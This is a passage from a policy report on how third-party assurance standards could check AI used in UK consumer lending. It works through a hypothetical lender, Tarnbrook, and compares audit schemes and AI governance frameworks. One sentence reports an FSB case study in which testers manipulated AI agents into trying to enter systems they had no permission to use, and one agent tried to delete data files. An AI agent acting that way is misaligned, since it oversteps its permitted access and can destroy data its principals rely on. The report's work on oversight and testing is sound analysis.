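Suppose Tarnbrook asks an audit firm to confirm that "staff oversee the AI effectively". ISAE 3000 requires criteria to have five characteristics, and this criterion has none of them.

| Characteristic | What it requires | Where "staff oversee the AI effectively" falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps users make decisions | The FCA wants to know how many wrong refusals get through |
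| Completeness | Nothing is missing that could change those decisions | It ignores supplier updates and the power to stop the AI |
| Reliability | Different practitioners would reach reasonably consistent results | One might accept a signature, while another might plant errors |
| Neutrality | The criterion does not favour a particular answer | Tarnbrook could interpret "effectively" to suit itself |
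| Understandability | Users can tell what the result means | A director and a supervisor would read different things into it |

A practitioner who cannot get unsuitable criteria corrected must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. Offering limited assurance instead does not help, because criteria that are unsuitable for one level of assurance are unsuitable for the other.

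The audit firm could still do useful work through an agreed-upon procedures engagement. It would carry out steps that Tarnbrook had specified and report only the facts, for example that it reran 500 past applications and 12 readings changed. Readers of the report would have to decide whether 12 changes were a problem. The audit firm could also act as a consultant and recommend that Tarnbrook save its prompts, but neither kind of work would give the FCA a conclusion.

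Much of what people call AI auditing is closer to these services. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing whole AI systems, found that fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification. Most of the audits also lacked an external, independent auditor. The reviewers concluded that the audits were more like evaluations.

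Practitioners may presume that criteria are suitable if they come from law or regulation, or if they are relevant to the users and a recognised expert body issued them through a transparent process. A firm can also write its own, but the practitioner then has to examine them more closely and warn readers that the criteria serve a special purpose. If every lender wrote its own criteria for AI, the FCA could not compare the reports.

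### Four subjects for one report

A report on "accountability for AI" could be about four different things, and each would need its own criteria.

| Subject matter | The question at Tarnbrook | How far an assessor can test it objectively |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's management system | Does Tarnbrook have policies, roles and reviews for AI, and follow them? | Largely, from documents and interviews |
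| The controls around one AI system | Do the limits, reviewers, alarm and off switch for the lending AI work? | Almost entirely, by trying them |
| Outcomes for customers | How many refused applicants should have got a loan, and who were they? | Largely, once someone has decided what a right answer is and how many errors are acceptable |
| The steps a named person took | Did the head of lending take reasonable steps? | The facts and dates only, since reasonableness is a legal judgement |

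A good result on one subject is weak evidence about the others. Tarnbrook could have had an excellent AI policy and still refused Mr Pryce. It could also have had few wrong refusals in a year when its alarm was broken, simply because nothing went wrong.

Senior managers care most about the fourth subject, which is also the hardest to assure. An assessor can establish when a warning reached the head of lending and when she replied, but not whether her reply was reasonable in law. Auditors sometimes give opinions on legal compliance, but this is easier when the rules are specific. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about what counts as reasonable steps, so a criterion based on them would probably not be reliable in ISAE 3000's sense.

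A standard could avoid this problem by covering less. If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a subject, a practitioner can give assurance on that aspect and may need to make clear that the report does not cover the rest. The practitioner could then conclude that the head of lending received every alert and recorded a decision within five working days, but not that she took reasonable steps. One report can also contain separate conclusions at different levels, such as reasonable assurance on the controls and limited assurance on her records.

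### Lessons from three working schemes

UK firms that hold customers' money or investments must keep them separate from their own, and most must have an auditor report to the FCA each year on whether they do. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates UK auditors, published a standard for this work in November 2015. According to the FRC (2015), more than 1,500 firms then held over £100 billion of client assets and £11 trillion of other custody assets.

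In the client-assets scheme, the FCA sets the rules that auditors assess firms against and prescribes the form of the report, while the FRC's standard governs how auditors do the work. An "assurance standard for AI" might therefore mean either a set of criteria for firms or a standard for auditors, and a working scheme would need both.

Under the FRC's *Providing Assurance on Client Assets to the Financial Conduct Authority* (2019), the auditor normally gives one opinion on whether the firm's systems were adequate throughout the period and another on whether the firm complied with the rules on the last day. The auditor lists every breach that comes to light, however minor, and the firm explains each one and says what it did to put it right. Any breach rules out a clean opinion on the systems. If the breaches are isolated, the opinion is that the systems were adequate "except for" those items.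 If the failures are systemic, the opinion is adverse. A firm with no breaches can still get a bad opinion, because it may have had poor systems and avoided breaches by luck.

For a lender's AI, this format would be more informative than a certificate. Tarnbrook's report would have listed the 2 March change, the unapproved increase in the loan limit and the missing bank statements, with the firm's explanation beside each. The standard also requires auditors to presume that the firm may become insolvent, and to ask whether its records would let someone return the assets without delay. An AI assessor could similarly presume that a customer will dispute a refusal two years later.

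UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, says the standard has improved audit quality and given firms a clearer view of what auditors require. It also says auditors typically use the standard as a starting point for their own interpretations of the FCA's rules, so even detailed rules leave some room for disagreement.

The US scheme relies mainly on executives personally certifying their company's reports. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its quarterly and annual reports, and to confirm that they have evaluated its controls and told the auditors about significant deficiencies. Management must also assess the company's controls over financial reporting each year, usually against a framework from COSO, a group of US accounting and finance associations.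 At larger companies, an outside auditor gives a separate opinion on these controls. The controls cannot be judged effective if they have even one "material weakness", meaning a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error going uncaught.

The executives sign personally, but the auditor gives an opinion on the company's controls, not on whether the executives behaved reasonably. A UK scheme for AI could work the same way, with the head of lending signing a statement about the lending AI and an assessor testing it. The weakness is that an executive may sign because the people below have signed. The Abarca case shows that a chain of confirmations is worth little if nobody checks what the confirmations are based on.

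In a service-organisation report, one practitioner examines a supplier's controls and the supplier's customers share the findings. Without such a report, a payroll bureau or cloud provider with hundreds of customers would have to admit hundreds of auditors. Reports on controls that affect customers' financial reporting follow ISAE 3402 internationally, and the US equivalent is called a SOC 1 report. SOC 2 reports cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, usually at least six months.

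These reports can leave out the supplier's subcontractors, and they often list controls that the customer has to operate. Tarnbrook's supplier could therefore hold a clean Type 2 report that excludes the AI developer, whose update caused the fault, and assumes that Tarnbrook tests the readings. Under the FRC's standard, a client-assets auditor who relies on a SOC report has to assess the independence, skills and work of whoever wrote it. A standard for AI would need the same rule, and would also need to require reports either to cover the developer's changes or to state prominently that they don't.

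A newer audit shows that detailed criteria are the hardest part of an assurance scheme to do without. The FCA's tougher rules on how payment and e-money firms protect customers' funds took effect on 7 May 2026 and require an annual audit. According to the FRC's *Interim Guidance on Payment and E-money Safeguarding Assurance Engagements* (2026), a dedicated standard for these audits should follow in the first half of 2027. Until then, auditors can borrow principles from the client-assets standard or use the UK version of ISAE 3000. They can start early because the FCA has already written detailed rules to test against. For AI, the general auditing method exists, but the FCA has not said what criteria a lender's controls should meet.

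### Eight sample criteria for Tarnbrook

The criteria below show how specific a standard for Tarnbrook's lending AI would need to be. The pass marks are illustrative.

| Criterion | Evidence | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A senior manager is responsible for each component of the AI, and a named person runs it from day to day | AI register; current and past Statements of Responsibilities | Every component, with no gaps in the dates |
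| 2. Tarnbrook can reconstruct any refusal | Files for refusals that the assessor picks at random, including documents, figures, versions, prompt, output and the reviewer's notes | 59 complete files out of 59 |
| 3. Few applicants receive a wrong refusal | Independent underwriters rework random refusals from the original documents | At most 4 wrong out of 181 |
| 4. Reviewers catch the AI's errors | 100 planted errors of the kinds the AI makes, and 100 sound refusals | At least 80 errors caught; at most 5 sound refusals overturned |
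| 5. Tarnbrook notices faults and can stop the AI | Two unannounced drills with faulty cases, one at a weekend | In both, an alert within a week and a full stop within four hours of it |
| 6. Tarnbrook tests and approves every change to the model, prompt, cut-off or loan limit | Change log, compared with the supplier's release notes and the nightly test results | Every change; for unannounced ones, within two working days of detection |
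| 7. Refused applicants can correct the figures about them | Refusal letters; log of corrections | 59 letters out of 59 list the figures; staff rework every corrected case within five working days |
| 8. The senior manager responds to warnings | Alerts, emails and minutes with their original dates | For every alert, a decision within five working days and a later check that it worked |

In the spring of 2026 Tarnbrook might have met the first criterion, which needs only paperwork, but it would have failed most of the others. Its files lacked the bank statement and the prompt, its reviewers caught 40 of 100 planted errors, and nobody tested the 2 March change.

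Some of the criteria depend on each other. A head of lending could satisfy criterion 8 by setting the alarm threshold so high that the alarm never went off, and only the drills in criterion 5 would expose this. Planted errors have to vary from year to year, or staff will learn to recognise them.

No test can settle what the pass marks should be. A 5% limit on wrong refusals would allow up to 75 a month at Tarnbrook. The firm has an interest in a generous limit, and an assessor has no special authority to set the limit, so a regulator or a body that includes consumers should set it.

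The standard would also need a rule for combining the results. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a prototype that rates each stage of an AI system's life from 1 to 4 and gives the whole system the rating of its weakest stage, so a firm cannot hide one serious failure behind seven passes. The lowest rating is for inadequate access, so a supplier that refuses to hand over evidence lowers the overall rating. A supervisor would learn more from a list of exceptions in the style of the client-assets report, and the standard could require both the rating and the list.

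### How many decisions to test

The figure of 59 in the table is the smallest sample that lets an assessor who finds no incomplete files say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of Tarnbrook's files are incomplete. If 5% were incomplete, the chance that one random file is complete would be 0.95, and the chance that 59 in a row are complete would be 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times, or about 4.9%. If more than 5% were incomplete, the chance would be lower still. With 58 files the chance is 5.1%, which is just too high.

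To support a failure rate below 1%, the assessor needs 299 clean results, because a system that failed 1% of the time would have just under a 5% chance of producing that many in a row (0.99^299). As a rough guide, the sample size needed is three divided by the failure rate.

Allowing no failures makes the test harsh on good firms. If Tarnbrook's true failure rate were 1%, well below a 5% limit, a sample of 59 would contain at least one failure 45% of the time. Larger samples that tolerate a few failures give the same confidence and reject good firms less often.

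| Failures allowed | Sample to support a rate under 5% | Sample to support a rate under 1% | Chance that a firm with a true rate of 1% passes the 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 913 | 96% |

Criterion 3 uses the last row because some refusals will inevitably be wrong. About 4% of Tarnbrook's final refusals are wrong, which is within the 5% limit, but the firm would pass only about 15% of the time. A sample of 181 cannot reliably distinguish 4% from 5%, so a firm needs an error rate well below the limit to pass reliably. The assessor must also fix the sample size before starting. If a firm fails with 59 cases and keeps adding more until it passes, the test no longer provides 95% confidence.

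The arithmetic assumes that the assessor picks cases at random and recognises every failure among them. If the underwriters who rework the refusals spot only 80% of the wrong ones, a result that seems to show a failure rate below 5% supports only a rate below 6.25%. The 95% confidence level accounts only for chance in which cases are picked. For reasonable assurance, the assessor also has to judge whether the records are genuine and the criteria cover the right things.

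A good overall result can hide a bad one for a small group. After the March update, Tarnbrook wrongly refused about 50 people a month for having a new job, out of about 1,550 refusals. A random sample of 59 refusals would have had about a 14% chance of including none of them. If the assessor had drawn even ten of the refusals that cited a new job, perhaps half of which were wrong, that chance would have been about one in 1,000. A standard should therefore require separate samples for the groups and reasons where errors are most likely. The FRC's client-assets standard leaves the choice of items to the auditor's judgement, guided by the risk of a breach. For AI, a fixed minimum combined with that kind of judgement would probably work better than either alone.

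### When the model changes

A sample supports a conclusion only about the system that produced it. Suppose the assessor had drawn 59 Tarnbrook refusals from February and March and found nothing wrong, but only 30 of them came after the language model changed. Those 30 would support the conclusion that the new version's failure rate was below about 9.5%, not 5%, because the other 29 came from the old version.

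The client-assets standard partly deals with systems that change. If a firm changes its controls during the year, the auditor evaluates their design both before and after the change. The auditor must also warn in the report that its opinions give no assurance about any future date, since later changes may make them invalid. This approach suits a firm that replaces its accounting system every few years, but it suits AI less well because a supplier may update a model every month.

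*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audit findings should state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions fail. The proposal is for companies that build the most advanced AI, where, it argues, a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The same idea would work for a lender. Tarnbrook's report could state that it covers one version of the language model, one prompt, one scorer and loans up to £5,000, and that it lapses if any of these changes or if the nightly test readings shift by more than a set amount. The assurance would then have lapsed when the loan limit rose in January, two months before the model changed.

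The standard would need to define which changes trigger a full re-test, which need only a short check and which need a note in the log. A new font on the reviewer's screen does not matter, but a new layout that hides the bank statement might.

Continuous assurance would check different things at different intervals. Brundage and colleagues recommend thorough periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, automated monitoring of things that change quickly, and extra reviews after major changes or incidents. At Tarnbrook that could mean an annual review of how the head of lending supervises the process, the nightly run of 500 past applications, and a fresh sample after each model update. If the model were updated monthly, reworking 59 cases each time at 15 minutes per case would add about 177 hours of work a year.

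Tarnbrook's nightly test is only internal monitoring as long as Tarnbrook alone runs it and reads the results. It becomes part of an assurance engagement if the practitioner has checked the test cases and alarm levels, receives the results directly and can withdraw the conclusion. Someone has to update the 500 applications as applicants change. Tarnbrook also needs a plan for the days after a conclusion lapses, such as a lower loan limit or a second reviewer until new tests are complete.

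### Who could do the work, and who would pay

ISAE 3000 requires the partner in charge to be skilled in assurance and to know enough about the subject to take responsibility for the conclusion. The partner can use outside experts but must evaluate their competence, objectivity and the adequacy of their work. An engagement at Tarnbrook would need an auditor, a machine-learning specialist and an experienced underwriter, and the auditor would have to understand the other two well enough to challenge them.

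Few people can choose the right tests for a particular use of AI, judge whether the evidence is sufficient and challenge a firm's own rating of how important the system is, according to EthicAI's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. This is plausible, although EthicAI sells AI assurance and so benefits if firms think these skills are rare. It wants assurance for the financial sector to examine individual uses, tie each conclusion to evidence that a supervisor can see, and show how mature each practice is.

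The assessor must also be independent of Tarnbrook and its supplier. The ethical code behind ISAE 3000 lists several threats to independence, including self-interest, self-review and familiarity. A consultant who designed Tarnbrook's alarm should not certify that it works, and an assessor who earns most of its income from the supplier will be reluctant to fail the supplier's model. The FRC treats the new payments audits as public interest engagements, so its ethical standard applies to them. Its client-assets standard also bars a firm's internal auditors from directly assisting the external auditor.

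Independence is harder to protect when the firm under examination picks and pays the assessor. Brundage and colleagues recommend that assessors disclose financial relationships, that staff wait before moving between assessors and the companies they assess, and that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient assessor. They also recommend an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an assessor's accreditation. The FRC has disciplinary powers over client-assets auditors, but a specialist AI assessor that is not an accountancy firm could be outside those powers. A UK standard would have to specify who supervises these assessors.

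If an assessor wrongly passed Tarnbrook's system, the FCA might have relied on the report, the head of lending might have used it to justify her decisions, and applicants such as Mr Pryce would have lost out without ever seeing it. The engagement contract would probably give Tarnbrook some protection, often up to a cap, but the others might have no claim. Assessors with nothing at stake may be careless, while unlimited liability for a system they do not control would drive most of them away. A standard should at least require the assessor to state who may rely on the report and for what, and a professional body or regulator should be able to punish careless work. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting assessors who act in good faith, provided they follow established best practice and the protection does not leave a gap in liability.

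Most published cost estimates come from a different market. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that their lowest level of audit for a leading AI developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the next level $1 million or more. Examining one lender's use of a bought model should be much cheaper. If it took 40 days at £1,200 a day, it would cost £48,000. That is a little over £1 a loan for Tarnbrook, which makes about 42,000 loans a year, and £20 a loan for a lender that makes 2,400 a year.

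Small firms cannot reduce the sample in proportion to their number of cases. A lender with only 100 refusals a year would have to rework 45 of them and find no mistakes to be 95% confident that fewer than five were wrong. For Tarnbrook the equivalent sample is 59 out of 18,000.

Regulators have usually dealt with this by exempting the smallest firms. Under the FCA's new payments rules, a firm can skip the audit if it has not had to protect more than £100,000 of customers' funds at any time in at least 53 weeks. According to CMS's *FCA strengthens safeguarding regime for payments and e-money firms*, the FCA added this threshold after consultation and dropped a plan for limited-assurance audits of firms that hold no such funds. The FRC notes that exempt firms must still protect customers' money adequately and may choose to have an audit. Congress amended the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to exempt smaller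 listed companies from the outside auditor's opinion on their controls, but their management still has to assess those controls.

An exemption by size fits AI less well, because a small lender may rely on its model more heavily than a bank does and have nobody on staff who understands it. EthicAI argues that small firms should cover every practice, but in less depth. If 50 small lenders buy the same credit model from one supplier, one assessor could test it once, on applications from all of them, and share the report. Each lender would then pay for a short check of its own records, its reviewers and its ability to stop the system, since a shared report can't cover those.

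## Which existing standards come closest, and where do they stop?

Since 2023, standards bodies, governments and supervisors have published a great deal on how organisations should manage AI. Some of it resembles the criteria a lender's assessor would need, so Tarnbrook would not have to start from scratch. Tarnbrook's failure is a fair test of each document. A language model changed on 2 March 2026 and began to misread bank statements, and nobody corrected it for six months. A good standard would have made the error hard to miss, and following one for personal accountability would also have produced evidence of what the head of lending did.

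### A certificate for the way a firm manages AI

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. An annex lists 38 controls covering areas such as data quality, event logs and supplier relations. A firm picks the controls its risks call for and records why it left out the rest.

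An outside certification body, usually one approved by a national accreditor such as the UK's UKAS, audits the firm. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter visit in each year between full audits.

Suppose Tarnbrook had earned its certificate in February 2026. The auditor would have looked for a change procedure and asked to see it in use, and might well have found that somebody had raised the loan limit in January without a paper. But the language model changed a few weeks later, and the next visit would have come in early 2027. Even then, the auditor would have asked whether Tarnbrook followed its own process for supplier changes. The auditor's job does not include reworking refusals to count how many were wrong, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on error rates.

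The certificate also gives less information than the client-assets report, in which the auditor lists every breach. A firm with minor failings can keep its certificate if it has an acceptable plan to fix them, and outsiders usually see only the certificate. The firm also chooses what the certificate covers. Tarnbrook could certify its customer-service chatbot and leave out lending, so anyone relying on the certificate has to read the scope statement.

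Several large cloud and AI companies hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and the head of lending is most likely to see the standard mentioned in a supplier's sales documents. A certificate would show her that the supplier has a system for managing AI, but not how well the model reads a payslip from an unfamiliar payroll company.

Two companion standards appeared in 2025. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the certification bodies, including what their auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit should take. It partly addresses who is competent to do the work. ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect people. If Tarnbrook had followed it properly, there would be a written record of who might suffer if the system misread a document. Nobody can certify a firm against ISO/IEC 42005, because it contains no requirements.

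ISO/IEC 42001 has few requirements on individual accountability. It requires top management to assign responsibility for the AI management system and for reporting on its performance, but the person assigned could be a compliance manager two levels below the board. An auditor checks that someone holds the role, but has no reason to check how an executive responded to a warning.

### Frameworks that firms apply to themselves

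The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It sorts the work under four headings: govern, map (work out what a system is for and whom it may affect), measure (test it) and manage (act on the results). The framework is voluntary and NIST runs no certification scheme, so each firm judges itself. One outcome under "govern" is that executive leaders take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, but the framework does not call for firms to name a specific executive.

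In February 2026 the US Treasury released a version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for financial firms. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit that the industry set up, developed it with more than 100 financial institutions. It turns NIST's general headings into about 230 control objectives and gives examples of evidence for each. Firms answer a questionnaire to determine their stage of AI adoption, and those that use little AI have fewer objectives to meet.

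This is probably closest in form to the table of criteria that Tarnbrook's assessor would want, since it ties each objective to evidence, but it sets no pass marks. An assessor could confirm that Tarnbrook monitors its lending model and still have no basis for judging whether it is acceptable for 4% of refusals to be wrong, so two assessors could reach different answers on the same file. Firms apply the Treasury version to themselves, and nobody issues certificates under it.

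### The PRA's principles, which do name a senior manager

The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024. It covers banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. It has five principles: identify and classify models by risk, govern them, develop and use them soundly, have independent staff validate them, and limit the damage when a model performs badly. Its definition of a model is broad enough to include most AI, and the kind of complexity machine learning brings is one reason to put a model in a higher risk class.

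SS1/23 connects directly to the Senior Managers Regime. A bank has to pick the senior manager best placed to take overall responsibility for its model risk framework, and the statement lists what that person should do, including setting policies, assigning roles, ensuring that independent people validate models and can challenge them, reading validation and audit reports, acting promptly when something goes wrong, and making sure the work has enough staff and systems. Of the documents covered here, SS1/23 comes closest to describing the steps a named person should take over AI.

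SS1/23 still leaves two gaps. First, the person it names runs the framework and will often be the chief risk officer. If Tarnbrook were a bank, its head of lending would remain accountable for the refusals under her own Statement of Responsibilities, but SS1/23 lists no duties for her. Second, the duties it does list are general. "Promptly", for example, might mean two days or two months.

Each bank assesses itself against the SS1/23 principles at least once a year and draws up a plan for any gaps, and the same senior manager answers for that plan. PRA supervisors can question the result, but no outside assessor gives an opinion on it. SS1/23 does not apply to Tarnbrook because it takes no deposits and has no capital models. A small lender could still follow it voluntarily and would get a sensible set of headings.

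### What replaced SR 11-7 in the United States

American banks worked under similar guidance, SR 11-7, for fifteen years. The three federal bank regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the core of SR 11-7. Banks should test a model before they use it, compare its outputs with later outcomes, and subject it to "effective challenge" from people with the expertise, independence and standing to get it changed. If a supplier will not reveal a model's code or data, the bank should still learn how the model is designed and how well it performs, and keep monitoring it.

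The 2026 text also omits SR 11-7's section on what boards and senior managers should do. It describes recording the individuals responsible for key activities, from development to monitoring, as sound practice, but a bank could do this by naming a data scientist. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not binding. A bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for departing from it, although regulators can still act on a breach of law or an unsafe practice that results from poor control of models.

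The guidance's most important limit for AI is a footnote that excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing fast. This would split Tarnbrook's system awkwardly, since the guidance would cover its scoring model but not the language model that feeds it. The scoring model worked as its designers intended on the figures it received. A good validator would have asked about the quality of those figures, which the guidance treats as a source of risk, but the guidance would not have covered the language model that produced them.

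The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models the same day. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a plan to ask banks for information about their use of AI, including kinds of AI that the current guidance leaves out.

Meanwhile, in June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that AI now came up in every bank examination. Examiners were asking lenders to map their higher-risk uses of AI and to say whether they had kill switches and knew their suppliers' subcontractors.

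On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence", the term an executive order requires for what US law had called AI. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, the framework has 16 components under six headings. Under the assurance heading, examiners look for evidence that controls keep working, such as adversarial tests, audits, independent challenge and documents. Another heading covers who monitors a system and who is accountable for it.

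How tightly a system is controlled depends on what happens if it fails. A simple agent that can move money may need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) sets out the four tiers, from tools under human control that touch no customer data (tier 4) to systems that act with significant autonomy and can affect customers or finances (tier 1). A system that automatically refuses loans would rank near the top.

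The framework fits Tarnbrook's failure better than any other American document. It covers the risks from vendors' changes to models, from systems that keep running while doing the wrong thing, and from "nested" suppliers with whom the bank has no contract. An examiner who worked through it would probably have asked about the AI developer behind Tarnbrook's supplier. But it creates no new requirements, and the OCC tells examiners that banks are not expected to assess themselves against it, so a bank cannot be certified against it. The bank can only guess how an examiner will apply the framework and keep its records accordingly.

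### Singapore's guidelines and the Financial Stability Board's menu

Singapore has gone further than Britain or the United States in writing down what it expects on AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on draft guidelines in November 2025. According to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), the draft covers oversight, risk systems and policies, controls over each stage of an AI system's life, and whether the firm has the people and capacity to use AI. MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight and risk systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and capability apply a year later.

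They apply to every financial institution and to all forms of AI, including generative systems. They would therefore cover Tarnbrook and its language model if it were in Singapore. Firms also have a practical handbook, part of a toolkit that MAS published in March 2026. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* treats the two documents as the core of Singapore's approach.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore's (MAS) own supervisors check whether firms follow its AI guidelines, which, like its 2021 accountability guidelines, are not law. The AI guidelines assign responsibility to boards and senior management as a group. The naming of individuals is covered only in the 2021 guidelines, so each firm has to connect the two itself.

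The Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body to which EthicAI made its case for assurance, published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 10 June 2026 and took comments until 22 July. The draft offers a "menu" of 12 practices for financial institutions of all kinds. Four concern the governance of the whole organisation, and the other eight concern particular uses of AI: judging their importance, choosing a model, managing data, explaining results, testing performance, overseeing the system, securing it and dealing with suppliers. The FSB does not intend the draft to set an international standard, and following it does not release a firm from local law.

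The draft asks for clear roles for accountability and suggests the usual three layers of business managers, independent risk staff and internal audit. Internal audit provides the "independent assurance" it mentions, so that assurance is not meant for readers outside the firm. The draft treats a supplier's certificates as one item among several in the firm's file on each use of AI, which can also include who is accountable for that use, test results and known limits.

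It also reports that some banks "certify" their AI agents, meaning that the bank reviews an agent, approves it for use within set boundaries, and records its status in an inventory. This is a sensible control, particularly when several departments share an agent. But the bank is certifying its own work, so a customer or supervisor who hears that an agent is certified has good reason to ask who certified it.

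The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) agreed with most of the FSB draft's account of AI's benefits and risks but opposed making its practices or case studies prescriptive. The final version, published on 15 October, remains voluntary. It adds material on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). One case study in the final version describes a large life insurer whose testers manipulated AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

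The changes on agents are the most useful for anyone designing a standard. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must get a person's approval, as CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports. The FSB dropped a line from the draft that told firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees", which supports the view that a head of lending cannot delegate to a model as she would to an underwriter. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes another passage, which says an agent's abilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. That is a good reason for any certificate to lapse when the agent's tools or prompts change.

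The FSB has no power over firms, so nobody checks whether they follow its practices. When the draft came out, the law firm Linklaters expected that firms might treat the practices as a baseline and that supervisors might in time use them to judge compliance with existing duties.

### The European standards that were supposed to be ready

The European Union's AI Act treats AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness as high-risk and sets legal requirements for it, covering risk management, data, records, human oversight, accuracy and a quality management system. The Act leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that meets it is legally presumed to have met the matching part of the Act.

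These standards could come closer than anything above to real criteria for judging a single AI system, because they have to make specific legal requirements testable. In 2023 the Commission asked for them by April 2025, but the drafters missed that deadline. The first main draft, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October 2025. That month the two bodies also adopted emergency measures to speed up the rest, aiming to finish around the end of 2026.

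The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, largely because firms would have had no standards to work to. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. CEN and CENELEC ran well over schedule despite having a legal mandate, a long list of requirements to work from and hundreds of experts, so the UK would probably need more than a year to produce an assurance standard.

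Even a finished set of standards would leave gaps. A provider of credit-scoring AI checks its own conformity, with no outside body involved. A lender that uses such a system must assign its oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and a provider's quality system must set out the responsibilities of management and staff. These requirements would help Tarnbrook's reviewers more than its head of lending, whose conduct the Act does not cover. Tarnbrook lends only in the UK, so the Act does not apply to it in any case.

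### The Adoption Plan's proposal for shared certificates

The UK's Financial Services AI Adoption Plan, published on the government's website on 14 July 2026, recommends that the industry launch a voluntary assurance scheme for AI from third-party suppliers (Recommendation 6). The industry would develop a common framework from the assessments that firms already carry out, perhaps with support from the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a body through which the sector works to keep its services running.

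Under the plan, a qualified assessor or a central body would examine a provider's AI against agreed standards in areas such as transparency, cybersecurity, reliability and data protection. The scheme could cover general-purpose models as well as finished applications, and the industry would review it regularly as the technology changed. It would follow the example of SOC 2, one of the shared reports on service suppliers.

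Regulators "may then accept" the certificates as evidence that any firm using the model had done baseline due diligence. Firms would send out fewer questionnaires and repeat less of each other's work, which, according to the plan, would cut costs and speed up adoption. Each firm would remain responsible for managing the risks of its own use. Later, a central body might take over the scheme, and regulators might count a certified model towards some of their model risk requirements. The plan calls for the standards as soon as possible but rates this recommendation medium priority, while seven of its ten recommendations are rated high.

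This could help a firm of Tarnbrook's size, which has little leverage over a large AI developer. A certificate on the language model could have shown whether anyone had tested it on bank statements, and on which kinds.

But the plan leaves open whether a certificate would lapse when the developer changed the model, and no supplier's certificate could cover Tarnbrook's own part in the failure. The word "baseline" is consistent with the PRA's existing warning that banks should not rely on a certificate alone for important arrangements.

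The recommendation does not mention senior managers. The plan covers them elsewhere, in a request for regulators to explain how existing rules, including the Senior Managers Regime, apply to common uses of AI.

Since July, there has been no public sign that the industry has launched the scheme or chosen anyone to run it, or that the FCA or PRA has agreed to accept its certificates. The regulators directly supervise four large cloud companies, but that supervision covers the resilience of their services and does not assess anyone's AI model.

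Less than a year earlier, the government had considered certification for the whole economy and held back. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in September 2025, considered ways to give buyers confidence in AI assessors, with options including certifying individual professionals, certifying their methods and accrediting assurance firms. The department judged it too early because the field was young, its techniques were still changing, and assessors had no settled standards for good work. Certification at that stage could have given credibility to poor assessments and locked in immature methods.

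The department chose to start with groundwork: a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills assessors need, and terms for the information companies should give them. Professional certification could come later. The Adoption Plan's scheme depends on the same groundwork, because a certificate for a language model is only as reliable as the assessor behind it. Fifteen months later, the department's caution still looks right to me for assessors' opinions on whole systems. I am less convinced by it for narrow, repeatable tests, such as having the model reread a fixed set of bank statements after each update, which need less judgement and could begin sooner.

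### Do regulators accept any of this as proof of reasonable steps?

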